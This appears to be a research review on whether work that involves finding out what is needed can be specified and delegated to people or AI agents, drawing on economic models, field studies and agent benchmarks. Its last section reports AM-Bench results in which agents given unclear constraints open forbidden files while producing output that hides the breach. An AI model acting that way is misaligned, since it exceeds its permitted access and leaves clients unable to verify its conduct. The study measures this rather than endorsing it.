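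The first task could easily be a piece of discovery that is short and skilled but slow to explain. Claim 3, that the specification cannot be separated from the person who does the work, then becomes a claim that the hand-off between finding out and carrying out costs so much that one person should do both. In this example the margin is thin. If AI-drafted notes cut the first hand-off from 3 hours to 2.8, three specialists would become the cheapest arrangement.

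Treating a signed-off specification as a cheap place to divide the work assumes that the specification is right. In this model, work only moves forward. If claim 2 is true, the person carrying out the specification will sometimes find something the investigator missed and have to pass the work back. When that happens, the firm pays for the hand-off at least twice. Demirer and colleagues have not tested this part of the model, because firms have not yet had time to redesign many jobs around AI.

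### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, concentrate on the cost of separating tasks. They consider a job made of two tasks, one of which AI can do. The AI can either help a worker who goes on doing both, or do its task alone and leave the worker with the other. Put informally, separating them makes sense when

cost of the AI doing the task alone + cost of separating it < cost of leaving it in the job, with AI helping

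If separating a task from the rest of a job costs little, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over the task and narrows the job. Whether the number of jobs then falls depends on demand. As Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* explains, there is still plenty of work as long as lower prices bring in enough extra business, and cuts begin when they no longer do. If separation is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing them.

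Travel agents sold a weak bundle of services. Booking websites took over the searching and ticketing, and employment in the trade is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak, according to Silicon Continent's essay. The remaining agents moved upmarket and began charging fees for planning trips. Average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Part of the agents' remaining work is presumably finding out what kind of trip the customer wants.

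In Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*, Garicano uses the head of engineering at a manufacturing plant as an example of a job that is hard to split up. She decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, negotiates the plan with the workers and her superiors, and finds the resources to carry it out. He argues that these tasks are very hard to specify in advance and affect one another, and that even an AI that excelled at most of them could not walk the factory floor and talk a manager into redesigning a process. The example combines two difficulties. One is discovery, because where a machine should go depends partly on what the workers will accept, which she learns by negotiating. The other is persuasion, because she would have to win over a reluctant manager even with a perfect specification.

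The essay on tasks and jobs gives some reasons why a bundle might be strong. One is unpredictable demand, as when a routine call about a software bug turns up a much worse problem with the customer's account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating the delicate parts of calls from the routine ones would mean switching between AI and people too often. This is an example of claim 2, because nobody can assign a call correctly until someone has partly dealt with it.

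Doing one task can also make a worker better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. This supports a version of claim 3, though an AI system that read both the patient's notes and the scan might gain in the same way. Garicano also points to joint responsibility. If an AI drafts a document, a person signs it and the document is wrong, it may be impossible to tell whose contribution failed. This is a reason for one person to be responsible for the whole, even when the brief is clear.

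The model takes two named tasks and the cost of separating them as given, so it cannot show whether discovery and execution form a strong bundle. That has to be measured, and few people have done so. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), the summary of a talk in a Princeton webinar series, acknowledges a lack of good research on which bundles will survive. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) likewise notes that there is little direct evidence on how AI affects bundles of tasks within real projects.

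### Relying on the check instead of the brief

A buyer who cannot describe the result they want may still recognise it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task, c_A, with the cost to a person of verifying the result, c_H. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering c_A, while c_H stays high because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether the work succeeded. Work that is cheap to automate is in the "safe industrial zone" if people can afford to verify it and in the "runaway risk zone" if they cannot. Work that AI cannot yet do cheaply is "human artisan" if people can verify it and "pure tacit" if they cannot.

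A client can therefore sometimes delegate a task without specifying it. Someone who cannot describe the logo they want can look through twenty and pick one. Catalini and colleagues observe that AI products first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code, where users could judge the output in seconds. This kind of delegation requires that c_A and c_H are both low compared with the value of the result, and that the client can recognise a good result on sight. This is a serious problem for claim 1, because such a client may not need a full brief.

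The retailer's report falls in the runaway risk zone because an AI agent could write a plausible page for almost nothing and the managing director could not check it cheaply. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow because agents are improving faster than people's capacity to check them. They also expect firms to use unchecked work because it is profitable in the short run. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both systems miss the same errors. A second system given the retailer's brief might well have approved the price survey.

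They add that people learn to check work by first doing it. If AI takes over the routine tasks junior staff used to do, fewer people will gain the experience that made the analyst suspicious of an 80% drop. Still, they expect agents to eventually take on discovery, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, while people concentrate on setting the aim and taking responsibility for the result. In the work discussed here, though, setting the aim is a large part of the job, and the framework does little to explain how people do it.

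Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic about work that is hard to check. They propose that if a part is too subjective or takes too many resources to verify, the delegator should keep splitting it until each piece matches a test that someone can run. This challenges the claim that discovery-heavy work cannot be divided, because it treats difficulty in checking as a reason to divide the work further.

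The rule works if the whole is right whenever every part is right. This requires something like Simon's condition that the parts barely affect one another. In the retailer's case, every part of the price study could have passed its test without anyone testing the decision to study prices. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that their rule does not suit some work. They expect a highly subjective task, such as designing a logo, to need a person who supplies the values through repeated feedback, and they accept that monitoring costs may make a human the cheaper choice for high-stakes work.

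Tomašev and colleagues' account of how bad briefs arise is closer to the retailer's problem. Senior people wrongly assume that juniors know what they know, so they give under-specified requests, and the juniors do not like to object. An AI agent trained to follow instructions may be just as reluctant, and when agents pass work to other agents, a small misunderstanding can spread from each agent to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question requests that are permissible but ambiguous. An agent that had asked the managing director whether sales had really fallen would have been more useful than one that split the price survey perfectly.

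### A ten-hour job with and without discovery

A small illustration with invented figures shows how these costs combine. Jobs A and B each take a professional ten hours to do alone.

Job A resembles the contract translation. The professional needs half an hour to brief an AI and one hour to check each attempt, and 80% of attempts succeed. Demirer and colleagues' formula gives an expected checking time of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 hours, so the expected total is 1.75 hours.

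In Job B, the professional spends six of the ten hours finding out what to produce. The remaining work is the same as Job A, so Job B takes 6 + 1.75, or 7.75 hours. An AI that succeeded every time would cut Job A to 1.5 hours but Job B only to 7.5.

Fast execution can also help with discovery. Suppose the professional asks the AI for three rough versions and spends an hour on each, using its flaws to work out what the client actually needs. If those three hours replace the original six, Job B takes 4.75 hours.

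| | Discovery | Brief | Checking | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Job B | 6 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 7.75 |
| Job B with three drafts | 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4.75 |

The drafts have halved the time spent on discovery, but its share of the job has risen slightly, from 60% when the professional worked alone to 63%. If the professional learns nothing from the drafts, the six hours of enquiry still have to follow, so drafting first is worthwhile only if the chance of learning nothing is below one half.

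The odds depend on what is missing. Drafts work well for bringing out preferences, because clients often know what they dislike when they see it. They work much less well for bringing out facts that neither the client nor the AI has. Three drafts blaming competitors, store closures and poor service would have taken three hours and brought the retailer no closer to an answer, unless one happened to break down sales by region and product.

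The AI might also do the six hours of investigation. The professional would then have to check the finding as well as the finished product. If checking the finding took half as long as the original investigation, Job B would again take about 4.75 hours. A professional who approved the finding after a ten-minute glance would finish Job B almost as fast as Job A, and nobody could tell from the timesheet that they had barely checked the finding.

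### If handing work over becomes cheap

Strong bundles stay together because separating them is expensive, but AI may be making it cheap, a difficulty Garicano raises himself. According to the Markus' Academy summary of the talk, the real threat to workers is unbundling rather than automation. As coordination costs fall, AI takes over more of the tasks, and the remaining job pays less because more people can do it.

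In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports how Garicano illustrated the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's argument that the cost of coordinating specialists limits how narrow a specialism can become, which is why no historian studies only a few years. Garicano imagined an expert on 13 May 1775 whose extra depth would never be worth the trouble of coordinating with the experts on 12 and 14 May. Coordinating with an AI system costs almost nothing, so the limit may no longer hold. Garicano also denied that unpredictability alone makes work safe. A receptionist never knows what the next visitor will want, but a kiosk may still take over because most requests are easy. Discovery therefore protects a job, if at all, only where it is hard to find out what is needed.

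Easier coordination does not always lead to narrower jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a machine with standard interfaces splits a job, while one that depends on its operator's knowledge of the context can widen it. Demirer and colleagues cannot predict whether jobs will narrow or widen. Easier hand-offs favour narrow jobs, but AI also shortens tasks and reduces the skill they require, which makes it cheaper for one person to do several.

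The effect on delegation is clearer in Bajari and Tadelis's condition, where cheaper coordination means a lower k. The hospital's buyer preferred cost-plus when each renegotiation lost $200,000 of value. If it lost only $50,000, a fixed price would be better however incomplete the design, because even a change that was certain to happen would lose less than the $60,000 that the builder's effort saves. Buyers could then hand over work with incomplete specifications and settle the changes as they came up. Claim 2 might still be true, but it would matter much less.

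Easier communication does not solve every contracting problem. Serôdio argues that even a superhuman AI could not write complete contracts, because some information is private. Workers know their own effort and intentions but the firm does not, and greater intelligence on either side does not create trust. He adds that workers hide more of their knowledge when they learn that their employer will use it to train AI.

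Finance, however, would have told the retail analyst about the accounting change if asked. An AI agent that could query every department with no effort might have asked routinely and found the change in minutes. But asking departments would not have revealed whether customers in the north would shop online if the chain closed its stores there, because no department knows.

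## Studies of researchers, consultants and engineers at work

The economic models depend on how often a plan turns out to be wrong and how long discovery takes, and they mostly assume values for both. Psychologists, design researchers and software engineers have studied these questions by watching professionals, questioning them or describing projects they took part in themselves. Few set out to test whether such work can be delegated, so most of their results bear on the three claims indirectly.

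### Laboratory results that nobody predicted

For *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university. He followed projects that had just started or were about to start, recorded the weekly meetings at which scientists presented new results, and interviewed the presenters before and after. He relied mainly on the recordings because the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed.

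*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 meetings at three laboratories. The scientists reported 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of them (53%) contradicted their predictions.

When a result agreed with the prediction, the scientists usually went on to the next experiment they had planned. When it did not, they looked for an explanation, and in 196 of the 223 cases they blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature. They knew from experience how often methods go wrong. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 of those appeared again. By then the scientists had started to believe these results, and they offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of them and blamed the method for only 33.

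For the plan of a research project, this supports claim 2, that nobody can finish the specification before the work starts. If each result had the same chance of matching its prediction, independently of the others, a plan that needed five correct predictions in a row would work about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker that the project's question can't be settled in advance. The scientists explained 27 unexpected results by theory straight away and 51 after a repeat, so at most 78 of the 417 results, or 19%, led them to reconsider the theory. Most of the other surprises called for a corrected method or another attempt, which a client could allow for with a larger budget without changing the brief.

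Dunbar and a student, Lisa Baker, classified the findings from four meetings at one laboratory. Of 70 experimental conditions, 22 came out as expected, 18 did not, and 30 belonged to exploratory experiments, which the scientists ran with no prediction, to see what would happen. Dunbar chose this laboratory because it had many expected and many unexpected findings, so the proportions may not be typical. The laboratories he studied were also all known for innovative work, which may produce more surprises than routine research does.

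Early in a project, the scientists ignored unexpected results unless they contradicted a central assumption of the field, but late in a project they pursued every one. A contractor hired only for the opening experiments would see unexpected results at the stage when even these scientists tended to ignore them.

Dunbar's evidence on claim 3, that the specification cannot be separated from the person who does the work, concerns groups more than individuals. A postdoctoral researcher working on HIV drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and colleagues at a meeting narrowed, extended, replaced or discarded seven of them. Colleagues also remembered what their laboratory had already tried. At 16 meetings, Dunbar counted 40 analogies with another case in the same organism. Scientists recalled a specific case in 31 of these, and 22 of those cases were earlier experiments from the same laboratory.

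An outside contractor would know of few such experiments, and the project's records might not help, because the scientists rarely remembered the analogies after the meeting. But several people in the laboratory could have supplied the missing case, so the work did not depend on any one person. Dunbar did not give the same data to outsiders, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done.

Clients may also resist what an investigator finds. Fugelsang and colleagues gave 32 students a theory about whether a pill could cause happiness, then showed them data on 40 patients. At first the students discounted data that contradicted the theory, but this bias had largely faded by the fortieth patient. The retailer's managing director, who already suspected competitors, might likewise have wanted more than one sign that sales were level.

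### Designers who change the brief

Art students often have to find their own problem, and the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied how they do it in *The Creative Vision* (1976). They asked 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago to choose from 27 objects, arrange them and draw the result. Some students quickly picked a few objects and began to draw. Others handled many objects, examined them closely and kept changing the composition. Students who explored more tended to make drawings that judges rated as more original. When the researchers traced the students years later, those who had explored more had been somewhat more successful as artists.

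This fits claim 2, since students who decided on the problem later tended to do better. But the study only found a correlation, and talented or committed students might explore more and also draw better. The study can't settle claim 3, because every student both chose the objects and made the drawing. Art teachers often arrange a still life for a whole class, but the researchers did not compare the students' drawings with any made that way.

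In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave the same brief to nine industrial designers from consultancies, who had between 5 and 20 years of experience. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train, thinking aloud in front of two cameras. The researchers had prepared information sheets on topics such as materials, the client's views and a passenger survey, and handed over the relevant sheet when a designer asked about its topic. Five design teachers then scored the designs from 1 to 10.

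Every designer interpreted the brief differently. One noticed that it referred to a litter "system" and decided that he had to deal with how the litter left the train as well as with the bin. He later went back to the existing way of emptying the bins, and dropped the idea of building a bin into the seat for lack of time. Another wondered about replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether that was outside the assignment. He was shocked to learn that the train's toilets were holes that opened on to the track, so he decided to change them too and asked to discuss the assignment with the railway. The teachers gave these two designs the highest overall scores, 7.0 and 6.6, while the rest scored between 3.4 and 5.6. But all nine designers changed the assignment to some extent, so the scores don't show that changing it leads to better work.

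Dorst and Cross concluded that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than fixing the problem first. They call this co-evolution, a model they borrowed from earlier researchers. In their main example, designers working on litter in trains learned from information sheets that newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, that passengers also left them on the luggage racks, that cleaners complained about collecting them, and that the railway was thinking about recycling. The designers saw from these facts that newspapers caused much of the litter problem, which suggested collecting them separately. With this partial solution in mind, they redefined the problem, checked it against their earlier ideas and revised the design.

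All nine designers had this idea and thought it was original, as did the 21 students who had worked on the same assignment in an earlier study. This is evidence against claim 3, at least for this part of the work, because 30 people working separately made the same discovery from the same information. Any of them could have written "collect the newspapers separately" into a brief for the others. The idea still left much for each designer to decide, and the finished designs differed a great deal, from a newspaper holder added to the bin to a rack on the end wall of the compartment.

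The recordings support claim 2 better, because the assignment kept changing as the designers worked. However, every fact they used was on a sheet before they began, so the railway could have made the connection itself and put it in the brief. The retail analyst, by contrast, needed a fact missing from the file. The experiment also lasted one afternoon, with no real client to object when a designer expanded or narrowed the job.

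Experience seems to make this kind of discovery more routine. The professionals asked fairly standard questions, such as what the company could make and how much it could invest. They compared the answers with what they would expect from a typical project, then concentrated on whatever surprised them, whereas the students tried to absorb all the information before organising it. If the questions are as standard as they look, a firm could teach them to other people or include the answers in the brief.

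Later research suggests that co-evolution also happens outside the laboratory. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, a study of a design team at work, found that episodes of co-evolution occurred regularly, that the team leader often started them, and that they tended to accompany expressions of uncertainty. Experienced designers frequently explore a problem by trying out solutions, according to evidence cited in *Designing in complexity*, although many engineering guides tell designers to define the problem first. A client who insists on an agreed definition before anyone sketches a solution may therefore get a worse definition.

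### Consultants and the client's diagnosis

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT who also worked as a consultant, thought managers often hire help before they know what is wrong. In *Process Consultation*, first published in 1969, and in later work, he described several ways of using a consultant. In one, the purchase of expertise, the client decides what the problem is, finds someone with the right skill and pays for an answer. Schein argued that this works only if the client has diagnosed the problem correctly, described it accurately, chosen a consultant who can solve it and thought through the consequences.

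A client can also ask the consultant for a diagnosis, as a patient asks a doctor. This is more flexible, but it depends on the client revealing what the consultant needs to know and accepting the diagnosis. Schein preferred to begin with process consultation, in which client and consultant work out the diagnosis together and the client remains responsible for the problem. In the retailer's case, the price survey would have been a purchase of expertise, while the looser brief, to find out why sales had fallen, is closer to a request for a diagnosis.

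One of Schein's own engagements shows how a stated problem can be the wrong one. *Organizational Culture and Leadership* describes his work with the senior managers of Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, from the 1960s. They wanted help with communication in their group. Schein watched them interrupt one another and argue heatedly, and he assumed that they needed to learn to listen. He told them so, and they agreed but carried on as before. He gradually realised that they argued because they did not trust an idea until it had survived an argument. They needed a way to keep good ideas from getting lost when someone was interrupted. Schein began writing the ideas on a flip chart, which the managers found far more useful than his advice to listen.

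The engagement supports claim 2, because the managers' description of the problem and Schein's first diagnosis were both wrong, and he learned this only by trying a remedy that failed. The engagement is weak evidence for claim 3, since anyone can write on a flip chart once somebody has discovered that it helps. It is also a single case, recalled by the consultant whose method it illustrates. Schein's clients often had problems with how they worked together, which they were badly placed to see. A company that needs a tax return filed, by contrast, can buy expertise with much less risk.

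### Deciding what software to build

Software companies sell custom work to clients who often struggle to describe it. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that specifying, designing and testing the concept behind a program is harder than writing the code. He considered syntax errors trivial compared with errors in the concept. Brooks thought the most difficult part of the conceptual work was establishing detailed requirements, including how the program would connect to people, machines and other software.

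Brooks argued that a client, even working with an engineer, cannot completely and correctly specify a modern software product before trying some versions of it. This is almost exactly claim 2. He complained that buyers still assumed they could specify a satisfactory system in advance and then invite bids to build it. He recommended building rapid prototypes, which give the client something to react to, and buying off-the-shelf software wherever possible. A company that adapts its procedures to a standard program accepts someone else's specification instead of writing its own, much as Simon's architect could do by using a standard design.

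Brooks wrote from experience and gave no measurements. Surveys of people who work with software requirements have since provided some. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports answers from 228 companies in ten countries, collected in 2014 and 2015 as part of a survey series of the same name (NaPiRE). One representative of each company chose the five problems most critical in their experience from a list of 21 and marked any that had been a major cause of project failure.

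| Problem | Share of companies that chose it | Share of those that blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 48% | 39% |
| Poor communication with the customer | 41% | 48% |
| Moving targets, such as changing goals | 33% | 51% |
| Requirements too abstract or open to interpretation | 33% | 37% |
| Not enough time | 32% | 33% |
| Difficulty separating requirements from familiar solutions | 25% | 18% |

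Moving targets fit claim 2, and about half of the companies that chose this problem blamed it for a project failure. Among the ten most cited problems, only insufficient support from the customer had a higher share, at 53%. "Incomplete or hidden requirements" could support either claim 1 or claim 2, because it covers both things the customer knew but did not mention and things nobody had yet worked out. A quarter of the companies complained of people who, like the retailer's managing director, could not separate what they needed from a solution they already knew.

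The explanations people gave support claim 2 less well. In an earlier analysis of the Austrian and Brazilian answers, respondents mostly blamed incomplete requirements on unqualified staff, lack of experience, poor knowledge of the customer's field, unclear business needs and badly defined requirements. If they were right, more capable staff could have written better specifications, and the problem is closer to claim 1, that specifying a task fully takes a lot of effort. However, people explaining a failure may find it easier to blame a colleague's inexperience than to recognise that nobody could have known what was needed.

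Companies that plan everything first reported similar problems to companies that use agile methods, which build software in short cycles and revise the requirements along the way. When companies were grouped by size and method, the five worst problems in each group were, with one exception, among the overall top ten. This result counts against Brooks's remedy, but only weakly, because some groups were tiny (only four companies were medium-sized and planned everything first) and companies with unstable requirements may be more likely to choose agile methods.

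NaPiRE's figures are opinions about which problems matter most, so they do not measure how many projects had incomplete requirements. About a third of the companies were Brazilian, and only invited companies could take part. *Req-Space* (2026), a study of software for reviewing requirements, still cites the survey as evidence of practitioners' concerns, but cautions that the survey does not measure whether reviews or tools help. The widely quoted Chaos Report, which attributes many project failures to requirements, is less reliable because its design has serious flaws, as Méndez Fernández and colleagues note.

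### A compiler that changed hands

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described something close to a direct test of claim 3, in which strangers have to work from what the original team wrote down. One team, group A, wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Another team, group B, set out to write a compiler for a slightly larger version of the language on a different machine, and decided to start from group A's program. Group B received the full program text with notes, lengthy written discussions of the design, and personal advice.

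Group B sent its proposed changes to group A for review. Several major changes ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. Members of group A spotted this immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. With their help, group B produced the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the program without advice from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that many unrelated additions had made it ineffective.

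Naur concluded that programmers build up a theory of their program. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part relates to the outside world, justify its design, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He believed that documents could not convey the theory, because nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules. He therefore thought that nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone, and that a company that had lost its programmers should usually discard the program and let a new team solve the problem from scratch.

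His other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it for several years, and they relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated program. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly ran into problems that the installers could easily solve.

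Both cases support claim 3 when a document is the only link between two people. They also show its limits, because a modest amount of conversation was enough. Group B did its own design work and didn't need a member from group A, only someone to review its proposals. A buyer could arrange the same help by keeping the investigator available for questions after the specification is finished.

The compiler case is also less clear-cut than Naur suggests. Group A had documented the facilities that group B overlooked, so group B's mistake was failing to see when they applied. Naur would say that nobody can write down how to see this. But group B may also have read hastily, and the case doesn't show whether a more thorough reader, human or machine, would have made the same mistake. There is also no comparison for the decay over the next ten years, and group A might have cluttered the design too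 if it had kept the compiler that long.

Naur says he either had these experiences himself or heard about them from people who did. He doesn't name the groups or count the proposals. Invent with Python (2025), a programming site, describes both cases as anecdotal. In his paper, Naur dismisses reports of success with particular programming methods because nobody had tested them in properly controlled studies, a standard his own evidence doesn't meet.

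### Briefs for a colleague and briefs for an AI

People may write a different brief depending on who will read it. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all extensive users of AI, to imagine managing a new team member. Each chose a project that would take a few months, such as building a note-taking tool or planning a home renovation. They spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI system. The order varied between participants, who then discussed both briefs in an interview.

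The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Both usually covered the project's reasons, goals and milestones. For a colleague, participants described an ambition, suggested possible directions and asked questions, such as whether the colleague agreed with the aims. For the AI, all 16 participants prescribed the outputs they wanted, half specified where to look for information, and one told it to wait for approval of its search criteria before starting a literature review. Petridis and colleagues compare the human brief to a compass and the AI brief to railway tracks.

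Participants thought that a colleague would work out what they needed, whereas an AI system would follow the instructions literally and continue in the wrong direction. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" might choose a sophisticated one that would be very hard to maintain, while a person would know to pick something simpler. Another said that much of a person's value lay in choosing which requirements to build first.

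These professionals were willing to delegate discovery and scoping to a colleague along with the rest of the project. That counts against the strongest reading of claim 3, although they expected to keep talking to the colleague and treated the document as a starting point. They tried to write a full specification for the AI, which takes the effort described in claim 1. The study did not measure that effort. Participants had the same 20 minutes for each brief, so the word counts show how they used the time, not how long a full specification would take.

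Participants also said that both briefs felt complete. Brooks would have been sceptical, since they had spent 20 minutes on a project meant to last months. Nobody carried out any of the 32 briefs, so the study cannot show whether the longer ones would have worked better, or whether either kind left out something important. The study records what a small group of enthusiasts believed about AI systems based on models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have surpassed. Anyone who wrote a rigid brief because they expected the reader to take it literally would have had no chance to find out that the reader could do more.

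Petridis and colleagues also review research on people who hire online crowdworkers. These people often start with only a vague idea of what they need, especially for creative tasks, and discover what they want by looking at incorrect work and then rewriting the instructions. This is more reason to doubt that a brief is complete because it feels complete. Brooks makes the same argument about prototypes for much larger jobs. The research supports claim 2 as long as an early attempt takes little time and money.

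The participants wanted an AI system to behave like a colleague only in some ways. They liked not having to motivate or persuade it, but wanted it to question their goals and point out ambiguities before it started. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the system could produce a rough draft to help the client decide what they want, do a quick test run of the whole task to reveal hidden constraints, and check in when it meets an ambiguity or reaches a milestone. The test run is the most promising of these for work like the retailer's, because a trial of the full analysis might have exposed the strange fall in appliance sales before anyone paid for a survey.

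## Experiments that remove information from a task

Researchers have used AI agents to measure how a missing detail in a brief affects results. They take a task that agents can do from a complete statement, delete part of the statement and run the agents again. The drop in results shows how much the deleted part mattered. In a further condition, the agents get the shortened statement but may ask a user questions, and the recovery in results shows how much of the deleted part a few questions can replace. OpenAI also tried shortened prompts on some *GDPval* tasks, but deletion is the main subject of the experiments in this section.

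In the complete version of one task, the agent has to prepare a payroll by calculating each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then saving them in a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The shortened version names the same files and columns but leaves out the calculation. The agent could ask what to calculate, but it could also work this out from the heading "Total Earnings", so the researchers have to find out which gaps agents can fill unaided.

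### Deleting one or two details

The payroll task comes from the study by Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They drew tasks from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code, and MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can choose and use the right tools. They kept only tasks on which agents did reasonably well with the complete statement, so that later failures would reflect the missing information and not a lack of skill.

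Their procedure has three phases. First, a language model marks each removable piece of the statement as a goal, constraint, input or piece of context, and scores it twice on a scale of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The name of an input file scores 0.5 for guessability because the agent can list the contents of the folder, while the name the client wants for the output file scores 0. The best candidates for removal have the highest value of

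criticality × (1 − guessability)

In the second phase, the language model rewrites the task without one or two of these pieces. In the third, agents attempt each rewritten task several times. An omission is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and others end differently, and benign if every attempt succeeds. Sometimes every attempt fails in the same way because the deletion has produced a different but valid task. For example, removing the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves "find all users", and an agent that lists everyone has followed its instructions. Pu and colleagues discarded these cases.

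The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Pu and colleagues chose this mix, so it does not show how often an omission matters in ordinary work.

Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, passed all 100 of the MCP-Atlas tasks when it had the complete task statements. A pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The model passed 60.5% of the tasks with one piece of the statement missing and 38.7% with two missing. When it could ask a simulated user questions, its pass rate rose by 13.2 points with one piece missing and by 41.9 points with two missing.

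| Pieces removed | Tasks | Passed without asking | Passed with a chance to ask | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 | 23 (60.5%) | 28 (73.7%) | 33% |
| Two | 62 | 24 (38.7%) | 50 (80.6%) | 68% |

When it could ask questions, Opus did slightly better on tasks with two gaps (81%) than on tasks with one (74%). Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to tell when more is missing. A larger gap may also be easier to notice. But the two groups contain different tasks, and they are small enough that the difference could be chance.

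The size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that Opus and two other models had each passed at least once, and a model that passed by luck might fail next time even with the full statement. They also included half of the MCP-Atlas variants because agents had always failed them in the sorting trials. Opus passed 14% of those 50 without asking and 70% with a chance to ask. It passed 90% of the 20 benign variants without help.

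In one experiment, replacing details with vague phrases lowered a model's pass rate more than deleting them. Pu and colleagues tried three ways of removing the same details from roughly 230 office tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model. It passed 30% of the tasks when they deleted a detail and 19% when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" for the exact colour of a table header. They think a vague phrase leads the model to guess confidently, while a missing detail may be easier to notice.

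### Finished work that breaks an unstated rule

An agent can fail by not finishing or by finishing in a way the client would not have allowed. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. Completion means the agent produced the required result through the required steps. Compliance means it kept to the rules about what it could open or change, and success requires both completion and compliance.

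The researchers adapted 48 short computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting folder permissions, and wrote six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context (for example, which source to use) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted each complete task and its six incomplete versions three times in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model, decides what text it receives and carries out its tool calls. The experiment had 20,160 runs, each with a five-minute limit.

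| Version of the request | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points and unclear context cut it by 51.3. With unclear context, agents also used about 60% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing entirely, agents finished about as often as with the complete request, but every finished job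 violated at least one constraint.

The 73-point figure needs some care. In one task, the agent had to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The complete request forbade opening protected profiles or validation files. The version without this rule also told the agent to use any readiness or validation material that looked useful, and described the forbidden files as if they belonged to the task. A human assistant would probably have opened them too. The ambiguous version tests judgement more fairly because the request still ruled out anything clearly secret. Compliance in the ambiguous version was 46.6%, although the descriptions again presented the forbidden files as part of the submission.

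A client often could not detect the breach from the result. Across twelve runs of one task, a DeepSeek model wrote byte-for-byte identical reports on a website's access logs, but it broke the rules on access in five of the runs. A client who checked only the reports would have accepted all twelve, so verification would also have required a record of what the agent opened.

Agents also rarely asked questions when the constraints were missing, doing so in only 4.9% of runs, compared with 31.8% when the goal was missing. A missing goal stops the work, but an agent can carry on without noticing that a constraint is missing. One of the harnesses ran in a non-interactive mode, which may have discouraged questions in general, but that would not explain why agents asked more often when the goal was missing.

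Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, so they estimated the effect of answering by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete request. This raised estimated success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Both estimates are probably too high, because the method assumes a perfect answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

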